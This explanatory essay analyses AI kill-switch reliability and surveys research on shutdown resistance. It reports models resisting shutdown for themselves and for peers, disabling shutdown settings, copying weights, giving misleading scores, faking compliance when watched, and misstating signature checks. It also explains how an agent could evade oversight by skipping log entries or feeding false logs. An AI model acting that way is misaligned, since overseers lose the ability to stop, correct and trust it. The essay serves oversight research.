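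The log is the most serious common cause of failure in this scheme. If the agent never writes the entry, every monitor that relies on the log fails, however many there are.

A second monitor can also stop the agent by mistake, so there will be about twice as many false stops if either monitor can trigger the cut-off. The designer could require both to agree, but then a failure in either one blocks the shutdown, and the chance of missing a real command rises to almost 2%.

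Figures like these need a lot of testing to support them. To be 95% confident that a link fails less than 1% of the time, a designer needs 299 successful tests in a row. For a failure rate below 0.01%, the designer needs about 30,000. Designers also learn little about the people around the software by testing it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists unclear escalation paths, weak control over changes and automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) among the conditions that affect whether anyone detects and contains a technical failure.

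### When the agent chooses where the chain breaks

All these estimates treat failures as accidents. The timing of a disk fault is unrelated to when somebody sends a self-destruct command, but an agent that resists shutdown can look for the easiest link to break and break it when the command is sent.

Suppose an agent would succeed half the time if it tried to keep a command out of the log, 5% of the time if it tried to disable the monitor, and 1% of the time if it tried to disable the cut-off. It will target the log, so the chain will work at most half the time. Making the monitor a hundred times harder to disable wouldn't change that. The chain might still be 97% reliable against accidents, and a designer who had tested it only against accidents wouldn't know that it was at most 50% reliable against this agent.

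The agent may also get more than one try. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Several agents can share the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving notes for each other in a shared software store, where an agent that had found a way around a restriction could tell the others. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to avoid shutdown, but sharing discoveries would help with either.

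A shutdown also depends on the people who order it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes four ways this might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to act, its systems may have been compromised, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. All four are very unlikely to happen at once by accident. But a capable AI could cause each of them by deceiving, persuading or coercing people, so Colgan and colleagues call the combination "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange".

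### AI monitors that make the same mistakes

A monitor that only checks a log doesn't need AI, but one that has to judge whether an agent's behaviour is dangerous will probably be an AI model, as OpenAI's is. Such monitors sometimes miss misbehaviour, so a designer might want two. The second helps less the more often it misses the same things as the first.

Research on other tasks suggests that monitors will often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or share characteristics such as a developer. Buying the monitors from different companies may not prevent this. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced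 a direct relationship with the other.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

To see what this could do to a kill switch, suppose two monitors each miss 1% of dangerous behaviour and their misses have a correlation of 0.77. The chance that both miss the same case is

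0.01² + 0.77 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0077,

or 0.77%. The second monitor catches less than a quarter of what the first one misses. With a correlation of 0.1, the chance would be 0.11%, the same as in the common-cause example. Watching for sabotage is a different task from forecasting, so the true correlation between two monitors could be higher or lower than either figure.

Having several monitors vote doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A designer could therefore let any one monitor raise the alarm, but would then have to deal with false alarms from all of them.

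Two AI monitors would need different training data as well as different developers to be close to independent. They should also look at different evidence. One might read the agent's written reasoning while the other looks at its network traffic, so that a misleading explanation fools only the first. They need separate computers and permissions, and neither should be able to receive messages from the agent or the other monitor. Sending their alerts to different people would also help. A fixed rule that doesn't use AI, such as stopping any agent that contacts an unapproved address, would probably share fewer faults with an AI monitor than a second AI monitor would.

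### Models that protect other models

Two AI monitors could also fail together if both are reluctant to have another AI shut down. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested eight models for this reluctance, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

Each model played a "critic" at a fictional company. It had to evaluate another AI, its peer, or manage the server files that held the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The researchers designed the tasks so that doing them faithfully would lead to the peer's shutdown, and they didn't ask the critic to protect the peer.

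*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a later replication, describes the six scenarios. In one, the critic had to grade a year of financial results that showed constant losses, and company rules called for a grade that would trigger the peer's shutdown. In another, it scored 20 of the peer's answers, which the researchers had chosen to make the peer fail. In a variant of this task, the critic could also access the shutdown settings. Two scenarios involved moving or deleting files on a server that was about to close. In the scenario closest to a kill switch, the researchers gave the critic a tool for shutting the peer down and told it to use the tool if the peer failed. They compared how the critic behaved when it thought someone was watching with how it behaved otherwise.

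The critic also had a record of how well it had worked with the peer, summarised as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

All eight models sometimes protected the peer by giving misleading scores, disabling shutdown settings, pretending to comply when they expected monitoring, or copying its weights to another server. They did so even for uncooperative peers, but more often for cooperative ones. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and argue that the peer deserved an appeal, which also breaks the chain but lets the operator find out.

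Having a peer also made models more likely to resist their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer present and 1% without. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found, in a separate experiment, an increase from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash, although not all of the four models tested resisted. An agent that regards its AI monitor as a colleague might therefore be harder to stop than one watched by a simple program, though neither experiment tested that arrangement.

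The replication covered five of the models and confirmed that they protect trusted peers more, but it didn't confirm the size of the effect. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points, and when the original researchers repeated their own tests of that model with the same setup, they didn't get their published figures either. The 99.7% figure should probably be read as a result for one version of one model at one time.

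The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This counts against loyalty to other AIs in particular and fits better with another explanation that Potter and colleagues consider, that safety training has given models too broad an idea of harm. They also mention role-playing, patterns in the training data and a genuine motive to preserve others as possible explanations. A monitor that spares a dangerous agent is equally useless to the operator of a kill switch whether it acts out of loyalty or general kindness.

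Researchers at Google DeepMind had earlier found that models almost stopped scheming to avoid their own shutdown when the prompt no longer stressed how important their goal was. Dawn Song, who led the California research, told Kahn that its prompts contained no such language, so that wording doesn't seem to explain why models protected their peers. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that Song's team warned that AI agents may be reluctant to flag failures or recommend shutdowns.

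A designer can avoid some of the conditions in these tests. The monitor doesn't need a history of working with the agent, and it shouldn't be able to change the shutdown settings. Its written reasoning may also reveal misbehaviour. In the replication, 99% of the runs in which the model Kimi K2.5 misbehaved included reasoning that identified a conflict with its instructions and justified going ahead. A second monitor could check for such reasoning, provided it didn't accept the justification. A program that only checks signatures in a log avoids this kind of misbehaviour entirely.

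### From an alarm to a pause

After a monitor raises the alarm, something still has to stop the agent. In the OpenAI procedure that Axios described in September 2026, staff do this. The procedure allows 30 minutes for the alert and another 30 for judging it, so an agent could keep running for an hour after the monitor detects something dangerous.

Staff have to pause the activity if they are still in doubt, but this relies on people following the instruction. If nobody answered the alert, the agent could keep running. A dead man's switch would stop it in that case, and the automatic shutdown that OpenAI is working towards would also remove this weakness.

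False alarms are one reason to keep people involved until then. Suppose a company monitors a million runs, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor that catches 99% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others will raise 99 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Automatic shutdown would stop about ten harmless runs for every dangerous one. Staff can separate the real alarms from the false ones, but they may start to dismiss them all when so few are real.

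An hour's delay would have mattered little in the Hugging Face breach, which unfolded over several days. The bigger problem was that OpenAI wasn't running the monitors that read a model's written reasoning on the evaluations involved. A monitor that catches 99% of dangerous behaviour but covers only 80% of runs catches about 79% overall.

People had also seen warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to an incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, a week after agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems.

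OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at or above the level of its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It has also written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Fortune reports that the new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have given more than a day's warning. That may be a little optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned in its investigation to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour.

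### Who can pull the plug

OpenAI can pause its own training runs, but an agent may depend on equipment that belongs to several organisations. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and colleagues, 2026), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes kill switches that act on hardware and buildings, on software, or on communications networks. At each level the action can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole site. Broader actions are more likely to catch an agent that has spread, but also disrupt more people who have nothing to do with it.

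The organisation that controls a switch may not have developed the AI. Before anyone can give an effective order, they have to find out where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who can carry it out and how to reach them. Afterwards, somebody has to check that the action worked.

Colgan and colleagues arrange the options in the United States as a ladder, from the most precise to the most disruptive:

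| Action | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the AI | Developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
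| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force a network disconnection | Network companies | There are many connections to block, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI escaped the control of the company running it, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power fast enough. If the companies involved wouldn't act, officials would realistically have to go to court, which takes time. They would also have to find the computers. Even then, cutting the grid connection might not shut the computers down, because on-site backup power has kept data centres running in two recent cases. Some new sites will hardly need the grid. According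 to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026), one research firm is tracking 12 projects that would use on-site power as their main supply, with a combined announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts.

The white paper illustrates the problem with an imaginary agent that a mid-sized firm has adapted from a licensed model and runs in rented data centre space. The model's original developer has no control over the agent. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations and creates so many credentials that nobody has a complete list. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Because the logs are false, a log-and-monitor kill switch at this firm would fail before anyone tried to cut the power.

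A bill before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI, with too little detail on how to stop it. Chips that need regular permission to run, like those in Petrie's design, would avoid part of this problem. The think tank CNAS (2024) proposed such "operating licenses" for data centre chips and noted that some commercial hardware already uses them. The licensing mechanism would have to be built into the chips before an emergency began.

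### Copies that keep running

Ending a process stops an agent only if no other process can carry on its work. Precautions that protect a system from accidents also make it harder to switch off. Many computer services restart automatically after a crash, for example, and such a service could restart an agent seconds after a cut-off ended its process. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a forum post based on a discussion with British officials, points out that software engineers regard any single point of failure as a serious flaw, and even plan for someone unplugging the power supply.

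The chain is less reliable when the agent has copies. If there are 100 copies and the operator has a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all is 37%. That chance is close to zero if the operator doesn't know about one of them. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so copies can run at many more sites than training can, including small ones that attract little attention.

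Reliability also depends on how quickly people respond. If an agent's copies double every ten minutes and people need an hour to detect the problem and issue an order, a single copy will have become 64 by then. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting power is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can respond, and their analysis is about agents that can't.

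The operator also has to decide which copies to stop. A popular model may be running for many thousands of people, and most of those copies will not be involved in the incident. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, which goes further than ending its processes because it also restricts new runs. But agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part.

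An agent's work can continue after the agent is stopped, even if no copy of it exists, because another agent can pick up the work from notes on the message board. OpenAI wiped the board in early July when it rebuilt the software store, and then restarted its evaluations. By 8 July, agents had made a new board.

A kill switch needs its own list of everything the agent has started, like the one Lu's shutdown controller keeps, and a way to stop each item on it. An agent with the right incentives would build only successors that obey shutdown commands, but a kill switch can't depend on the agent having those incentives.

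### Why imperfect safeguards can be good enough

Defenders of kill switches don't need to show that any one of them always works. A chain fails to shut the agent down if any link breaks, but when several safeguards can each stop the agent independently, it has to get past all of them. If five safeguards each stopped 80% of dangerous actions and their failures were unrelated, together they would let through only 0.03%. Even if some common cause disabled all five in 2% of cases, they would still stop almost 98%.

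This also means that an agent resisting shutdown can no longer succeed by defeating one weak safeguard, and each safeguard it attacks gives somebody another chance to notice. If each attack has a 20% chance of alerting staff, an agent that has to defeat five safeguards has a 67% chance of being caught.

OpenAI has some evidence that ordinary safeguards make it less likely that an agent will need to be shut down, although they don't shut it down themselves. The agents in the Hugging Face breach ran without many of the protections that surround OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later used the same kind of evaluation to test how often a model tried to compromise the systems around it, and found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold.

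Most systems that need stopping are not trying to prevent it. An agent may be stuck in a loop, following a mistaken instruction or working for someone who has stolen an account. Failures of the kill switch are then mostly accidents, and multiplying the failure rates of the separate safeguards gives a reasonable estimate of the overall risk. If the log-and-monitor scheme stops the office coffee agent 97% of the time, and the operator manages to unplug it in 99% of the remaining cases, only about 0.03% of attempts to stop it will fail. Feldgoise and colleagues point to refineries and chemical plants, where automatic systems that halt dangerous processes are standard.

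In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" because you can unplug a cable. He thinks local action could be enough for the kinds of incident seen so far, but that a worldwide cut-off would be almost impossible. This is compatible with the Brown white paper, since a company can unplug its own servers much more easily than a government can make it.

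Vermeer is more worried that companies won't use a kill switch they have, because shutting down a system disrupts their business and helps their competitors. Eran Kahana, a researcher at Stanford Law School, tells Hall that companies need to decide in advance how they will respond. Hesitation reduces reliability just as a faulty part does. If the people in charge held back in one emergency out of four, a kill switch that worked 97% of the time would stop the agent in 73% of emergencies.

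## How tested AI models respond to shutdown commands

Estimates of a kill switch's reliability depend on how often the agent cooperates. Researchers have started to measure this by telling AI models to stop partway through a task and recording what they do.

### Stop requests in the middle of a job

The newest of these tests, *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), cuts off a record of an AI agent's work partway through and adds a message telling the agent to stop. A model then has to respond as if it had done the work up to that point.

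The researchers used 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs to do by typing commands) and SWE-chat (recorded conversations between developers and a coding agent). They tested seven models with six versions of the shutdown request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests. One version was a plain instruction to stop. The others mentioned a human overseer, an emergency, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted budget.

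A control program outside the model offered it four options: stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the program to check the operator's digital signature before deciding. The researchers counted a model as non-compliant if it postponed, refused or went on proposing work.

Non-compliance was uncommon, at 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, but its rate on SWE-bench was only 0.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

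These rates leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the work, such as empty replies and some in the wrong format. The models registered a stop in about 97% of tests on SWE-bench and SWE-chat, but only 90.3% on Terminal-Bench. A kill switch that needs a particular word from the agent fails whether the agent refuses to write the word or garbles it, so the share of tests with a stop is more useful to a designer than rates that leave out some replies.

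Compliance also varied with the wording of the request, and was highest when the message said that somebody had cancelled the task. On Terminal-Bench, models failed to comply 1.1% of the time with that request and 6.4% of the time with a scheduled shutdown. Some models took the budget warning as a reason to hurry, even though it told them to stop immediately. Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

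Few of the non-compliant replies on the two benchmarks were open refusals. Watching only for refusals and postponements would have missed 83% of the non-compliance on SWE-bench and 71% on Terminal-Bench, because in those cases the model kept working. In a log-and-monitor scheme, this kind of resistance would leave no entry in the log.

### Checking who sent the request

An agent that reads web pages and files will sometimes encounter fake stop requests, so doubting a stop request can be reasonable. Models called the request suspicious in 38.6% of non-compliant replies on Terminal-Bench, though few of those models used the signature check. In another 22% of non-compliant replies, models prioritized the task over stopping.

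Models didn't always comply with shutdown requests that had a valid signature. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant replies came after the control program had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi K3 checked the signature and then postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted its finished work.

The researchers also ran a version without signatures on the two benchmarks, and hid fake stop requests in files and query results that the models read on Terminal-Bench. The table shows how often each model stopped on Terminal-Bench:

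| Model | Genuine request, signature check available | Genuine request, no signature check | Fake request, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |

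Six of the seven models stopped more often when they could check a signature. DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped less often, mainly because 20% of its replies registered neither a stop nor further work. The extra option to check may have made the required format harder to follow.

*ShutdownMod* concludes that agents without a way to check the source of a shutdown request face a trade-off between obeying genuine requests and resisting fake ones, since the models that stop most reliably for genuine requests are also the easiest to fool. This describes Gemini 3.1 Pro well but is too strong as a general rule. All the fake requests used the message about a human overseer. When Fable 5 received that message as a genuine request, without a signature, it stopped 96% of the time, compared with 1 in 32 for the fakes. It could apparently tell a lot from where the message appeared.

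The results support signing each kill-switch command. They also suggest that an agent can still have reason to finish its task after a signature confirms who sent the command.

### The maths-problem experiments

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, began this line of testing in 2025. It gave models a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it showed them a notice that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. A model counted as complying if it let the shutdown happen, even though it then couldn't finish the problems.

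In an early set of runs, Palisade told the models in advance to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI models still interfered with it at least once, according to Futurism. Codex-mini did so most often, in 12 of 100 runs.

Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish then extended the work to 13 models in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. ScienceAlert reports that eight of the 13 interfered with the shutdown at least once when they had no instruction about it, and six did so when told to allow it. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed the shutdown unless the researchers explicitly told them to avoid it.

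Those counts are a poor guide to how often a model interferes. Palisade used 1,000 runs per condition, according to BlueDot, which hosts an account of a small replication. With that many runs, a model that interfered once in 300 runs on average would have a 96% chance of being counted.

Rates varied widely between models. Grok 4 interfered with shutdown in 92.6% of runs without an instruction to allow it and 72% with one. When Palisade moved the instruction to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and should carry more weight than a user's message, Grok 4's rate rose to 97%. OpenAI's o4-mini interfered in 23.4% of runs with the instruction in its system prompt.

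These rates are much higher than most of those in *ShutdownMod*, but the two tests measure different things. The models Palisade tested could act on the computer, and obeying meant taking a step that would end their run. In *ShutdownMod*, the models only had to choose an answer, and the control program blocked any further work they proposed. The *ShutdownMod* models were also newer. Given these differences, the gap doesn't show that developers have solved the problem.

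### A habit of finishing tasks, or unclear instructions?

Palisade thinks the most likely explanation is that training has taught models to finish tasks. Developers reward a model for solving problems, so it learns to get around whatever is in the way. Petr Lebedev, a spokesperson for Palisade, told ScienceAlert that a person announcing a shutdown "just reads like another obstacle". As with the coffee machine, shutdown gets in the way of the task, but the model's tendency to resist it comes from training and need not involve any calculation about survival.

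Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation. The researchers had told the models both to solve the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, without making clear which mattered more. To test this explanation, the DeepMind team built a similar environment and varied the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each condition:

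| Condition | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown request arrives after the model has finished | 100% |

The team counted any action other than asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, even looking at a file before complying, so the 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's figures. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, with at least 500 runs each.

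The replication hosted by BlueDot had similar results. In it, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of runs under Palisade's prompt, and in none of 100 runs with instructions modelled on DeepMind's. With no resistance in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With none in 1,000 runs, it could be as high as about 0.3%.

The results in the last two conditions in the table are evidence against a strong survival drive. A model with such a drive should have resisted replacement, and should have resisted even after finishing its work. Palisade did find more resistance when it told models that they would never run again, but the DeepMind result suggests that a clear order of priorities can outweigh whatever effect such a warning has.

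The same conditions are less useful for choosing between the two explanations. Both predict that a model will stop once it has finished its task. Both are also consistent with the priority instruction working, because a model could have a real habit of finishing tasks and still obey a sufficiently clear order.

Palisade's follow-up results are harder to explain by ambiguity alone. When it told models to allow the shutdown even if they hadn't finished, and said this instruction took priority over all others, resistance fell but some models still interfered. Unclear priorities also don't explain why most models resisted more when Palisade moved the instruction to the system prompt. The DeepMind team tested Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than the team's prompts. It took this as further evidence that behaviour depends heavily on wording.

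The models may also have misunderstood the situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an instruction about shutdown, and in 89% of the much smaller number with one. In the comments, a reader asked whether someone sitting a maths quiz would hide their pen after being told to let a visitor take it. A reply compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that picking up a key would end the game might assume the warning was part of the game.

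Another commenter argued that the dispute missed the point. A model that avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its task is doing what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. An explicit instruction fixes one case, but developers can't list every unwanted action that would help with a task. Someone replied that a model pursuing a goal someone has just given it differs from a model pursuing a goal it carries from one situation to another. If a model has only the first kind of goal, a developer can add the rule that shutdown always comes first. The disagreement is partly about whether such rules will keep working as models take on longer tasks.

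Newer evidence gives some support to the worry about long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running work failed in ways the company's earlier tests hadn't caught. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. These findings concern the tendency that Palisade describes, though they didn't come from a test of shutdown.

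The *ShutdownMod* results don't settle the dispute either. Its requests to stop are explicit, which leaves less room for confusion, and some models still put the task first. But its instructions also list postponing and refusing as available actions, which a model could read as permission. On SWE-chat, 18.5% of the non-compliant replies with a usable explanation accepted the request in words but chose to postpone, without asking for more time. These replies look more like confusion about the options than resistance.

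The experiments are consistent with a tendency to finish tasks that clear priorities can override, at least in the settings researchers have tried. They give little support for a general drive to survive. The ambiguity explanation is better for a kill switch's operator, because instructions are easy to rewrite. But someone has to write the clearer instructions before an emergency, and it was hard to predict how differently models would respond to Palisade's clear instructions and DeepMind's clearer ones.

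### Messages that try to make an agent stop

A harder case is an agent that already has harmful instructions. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* introduces KILLBENCH, a set of tests in which a website's owner tries to stop such an agent using only text on a page. The agent's tasks include collecting personal data and looking for security weaknesses. The researchers put the text on the second page each agent visited, so any agent that hadn't already refused the task would see it.

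Researchers compared four kinds of text meant to stop an agent: a direct command to stop, a legal warning, a string of characters optimised by computer, and a message that an automated search had found to work on many models. The search-generated message stopped agents in 47.1% of runs on average, excluding runs in which the agent refused before seeing it. The direct command stopped them in 46.3%, the legal warning in 22.6% and the optimised string in 3.7%.

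Results differed widely between models. The search-generated message stopped one version of Grok 4.3 in 98% of runs. On average, the four texts stopped GPT-5.2 in 46.2% of runs and Google's Gemma 4 in 8.9%. Each figure comes from a single set of runs, so small differences mean little.

The messages worked far less often when the agent had instructions to ignore such messages. The search-generated message then worked in 16.4% of runs and the direct command in 7.7%. This is a serious weakness for any switch that relies on the agent's response, because whoever gives an agent a harmful task can also tell it to ignore orders to stop. In a log-and-monitor scheme, a thief who had taken over the office coffee agent could tell it not to log self-destruct commands.

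The messages also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of a set of harmless tasks without any message, 22% with the search-generated message on the page, and less than 1% with the direct command. A signed command to a particular agent would avoid most of these unwanted stops, but the website owners in these tests had no trusted way to identify themselves.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the agent always saw the text. If only 80% of agents visited the page with the message, and the message stopped 47% of those, it would stop about 38% of all agents.

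### Would the agent write the log entry?

None of these experiments tested whether a model would accurately record a shutdown command when asked. In *ShutdownMod*, the control program keeps the record. Palisade measured whether models interfered with the shutdown, and KILLBENCH measures whether they stop.

The stop option in *ShutdownMod* is still fairly similar to a log entry, because the model writes a particular word and a program outside the model treats it as a decision to stop. The instructions describe the word's effect, so the model doesn't have to infer it. On Terminal-Bench, these models registered a stop 90.3% of the time. If an agent wrote its log entry equally often, and the monitor and cut-off each worked 99% of the time, the whole chain would work about 88.5% of the time. This is a rough estimate for similar models doing similar work, and the figure could be far lower for an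 agent trying to keep running.

The tests offer limited evidence about the models' honesty. On the two benchmarks, every signature check run by the control program confirmed the request, yet in a handful of non-compliant replies the model claimed that the signature was invalid or that it couldn't authenticate it. When Palisade asked some models to explain their behaviour afterwards, many admitted to interfering, but one said it had followed the developer's instructions to override the shutdown, when the instructions said the opposite. These may be mistakes rather than lies, but either would be a problem if the monitor relied only on the model's account.

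The tests provide much less evidence about an agent that foresees the whole chain from command to cut-off. They begin when the request arrives, so they miss anything the agent might do to prevent it. *ShutdownMod* acknowledges that an agent which manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant. The delivery robot that stays out of radio range would get the same score, as long as it obeyed the commands that reached it. The models were also pursuing tasks set by the researchers, and they might resist more strongly if they were pursuing goals picked up in training.

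An agent with that much foresight might also recognise a test and cooperate until it was over. *ShutdownMod* asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The averages were 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use. Non-compliance on SWE-chat was lower than on Terminal-Bench but higher than on SWE-bench, so these results don't show whether models resist more when a test looks realistic. The tasks and scoring rules also differed, and the estimates don't show what the tested models had noticed.

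Real incidents can't yet supply the missing evidence. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two AI models to classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening.

To test the scheme directly, researchers could make logging part of an agent's job and keep a separate copy of every command. They could tell half the agents that a monitor will end their process when it reads the log entry for a command, and tell the other half nothing about the monitor. If the informed agents left more commands out of the log, that would be evidence that knowing about the cut-off makes agents less willing to log. To detect whether agents also try to avoid receiving commands, the test would have to give them some way to influence whether the operator sends one, which *ShutdownMod* recommends for future tests.

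## Making an agent indifferent to shutdown

If agents that knew about the cut-off left commands out of the log, a designer could change what the agents want. Utility indifference adjusts an agent's utility function so that the agent expects the same value whether or not someone shuts it down. Armstrong proposed it in 2010 because a capable AI would otherwise deceive or overpower the guard with the detonator.

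The repair in Armstrong's 2010 paper is meant only to keep the explosives working if the AI turns on people, which it may still do because the repair doesn't make it friendlier. An AI that rates its own destruction as highly as success will leave the guard free to press the button, because taking control of the guard would make its plan slightly more likely to fail.

### Adding back what shutdown takes away

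Armstrong's construction makes an AI indifferent to shutdown even if nobody understands its original utility function, u. An easier method would be to give the AI's destruction the same utility as a successful betrayal. But people would need to know betrayal's utility to do this, and if they knew it, they would set betrayal's utility to zero or minus infinity instead.

Let X be a random event with two possible results. If X = 1 the explosives go off, and if X = 0 they don't. Take all the possible futures that share the same history up to X, and call this set E. The futures with X = 1 form the subset E₁, and those with X = 0 form E₀. U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the average utilities of the two subsets. The new utility function, v, is

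v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀) if X = 1

v = u otherwise

Suppose the office coffee agent's average utility is 10 if X = 0 and 0 if X = 1. The formula adds 10 to every future in which the explosives go off, so both subsets average 10. Armstrong proves that the probability of an explosion then has no effect on the agent's decisions before X. The designer can make that probability almost 1, and the agent will still plan as if the explosives were going to fail.

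Armstrong suggests using a quantum measurement for X, because its probability stays fixed. If the agent could work out in advance that X = 0 was impossible, calculating U(E₀) would mean dividing zero by zero. An AI that rewrites itself would probably keep the correction when it changed the rest of its utility function, but the paper warns that this isn't guaranteed.

### The 2015 formula

Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to a shutdown button. A fixed score for shutdown can become wrong even if it starts out neither too low nor too high. For example, an agent that wins the lottery has more to gain from continuing to run, so it now has a reason to resist shutdown. The score therefore has to change with the agent's prospects.

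Let a be the action the agent takes before the programmers decide whether to press the button. U_N is the utility function for its normal work, and U_S is one that rewards shutting down. The combined function is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

E[…] means the expected value, given the condition after the bar and the action a. The first term of f adds the score the agent would have expected from carrying on, so it has no reason to prevent a button press. To remove its reason to cause one, the second term subtracts the score it expects from shutting down.

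If the coffee agent expects 10 from carrying on and 1 from a clean shutdown, f is 9, and a press is worth 1 + 9 = 10, the same as carrying on. If a new contract raises the value of carrying on to 50, f rises to 49, and a press is still worth the same as carrying on.

After a press, the agent can't change f, which depends only on its earlier action. It can raise its score only by doing what U_S rewards, so it stops. Before a press, an action a has the same expected utility, E[U_N | no press; a], whether or not the press comes, and the agent ranks its actions by this value alone. It will therefore give up no utility to change the chance of a press. The coffee agent in an earlier example would give up as much as 0.75 in utility to stay out of its operator's reach, but with this correction it would give up none.

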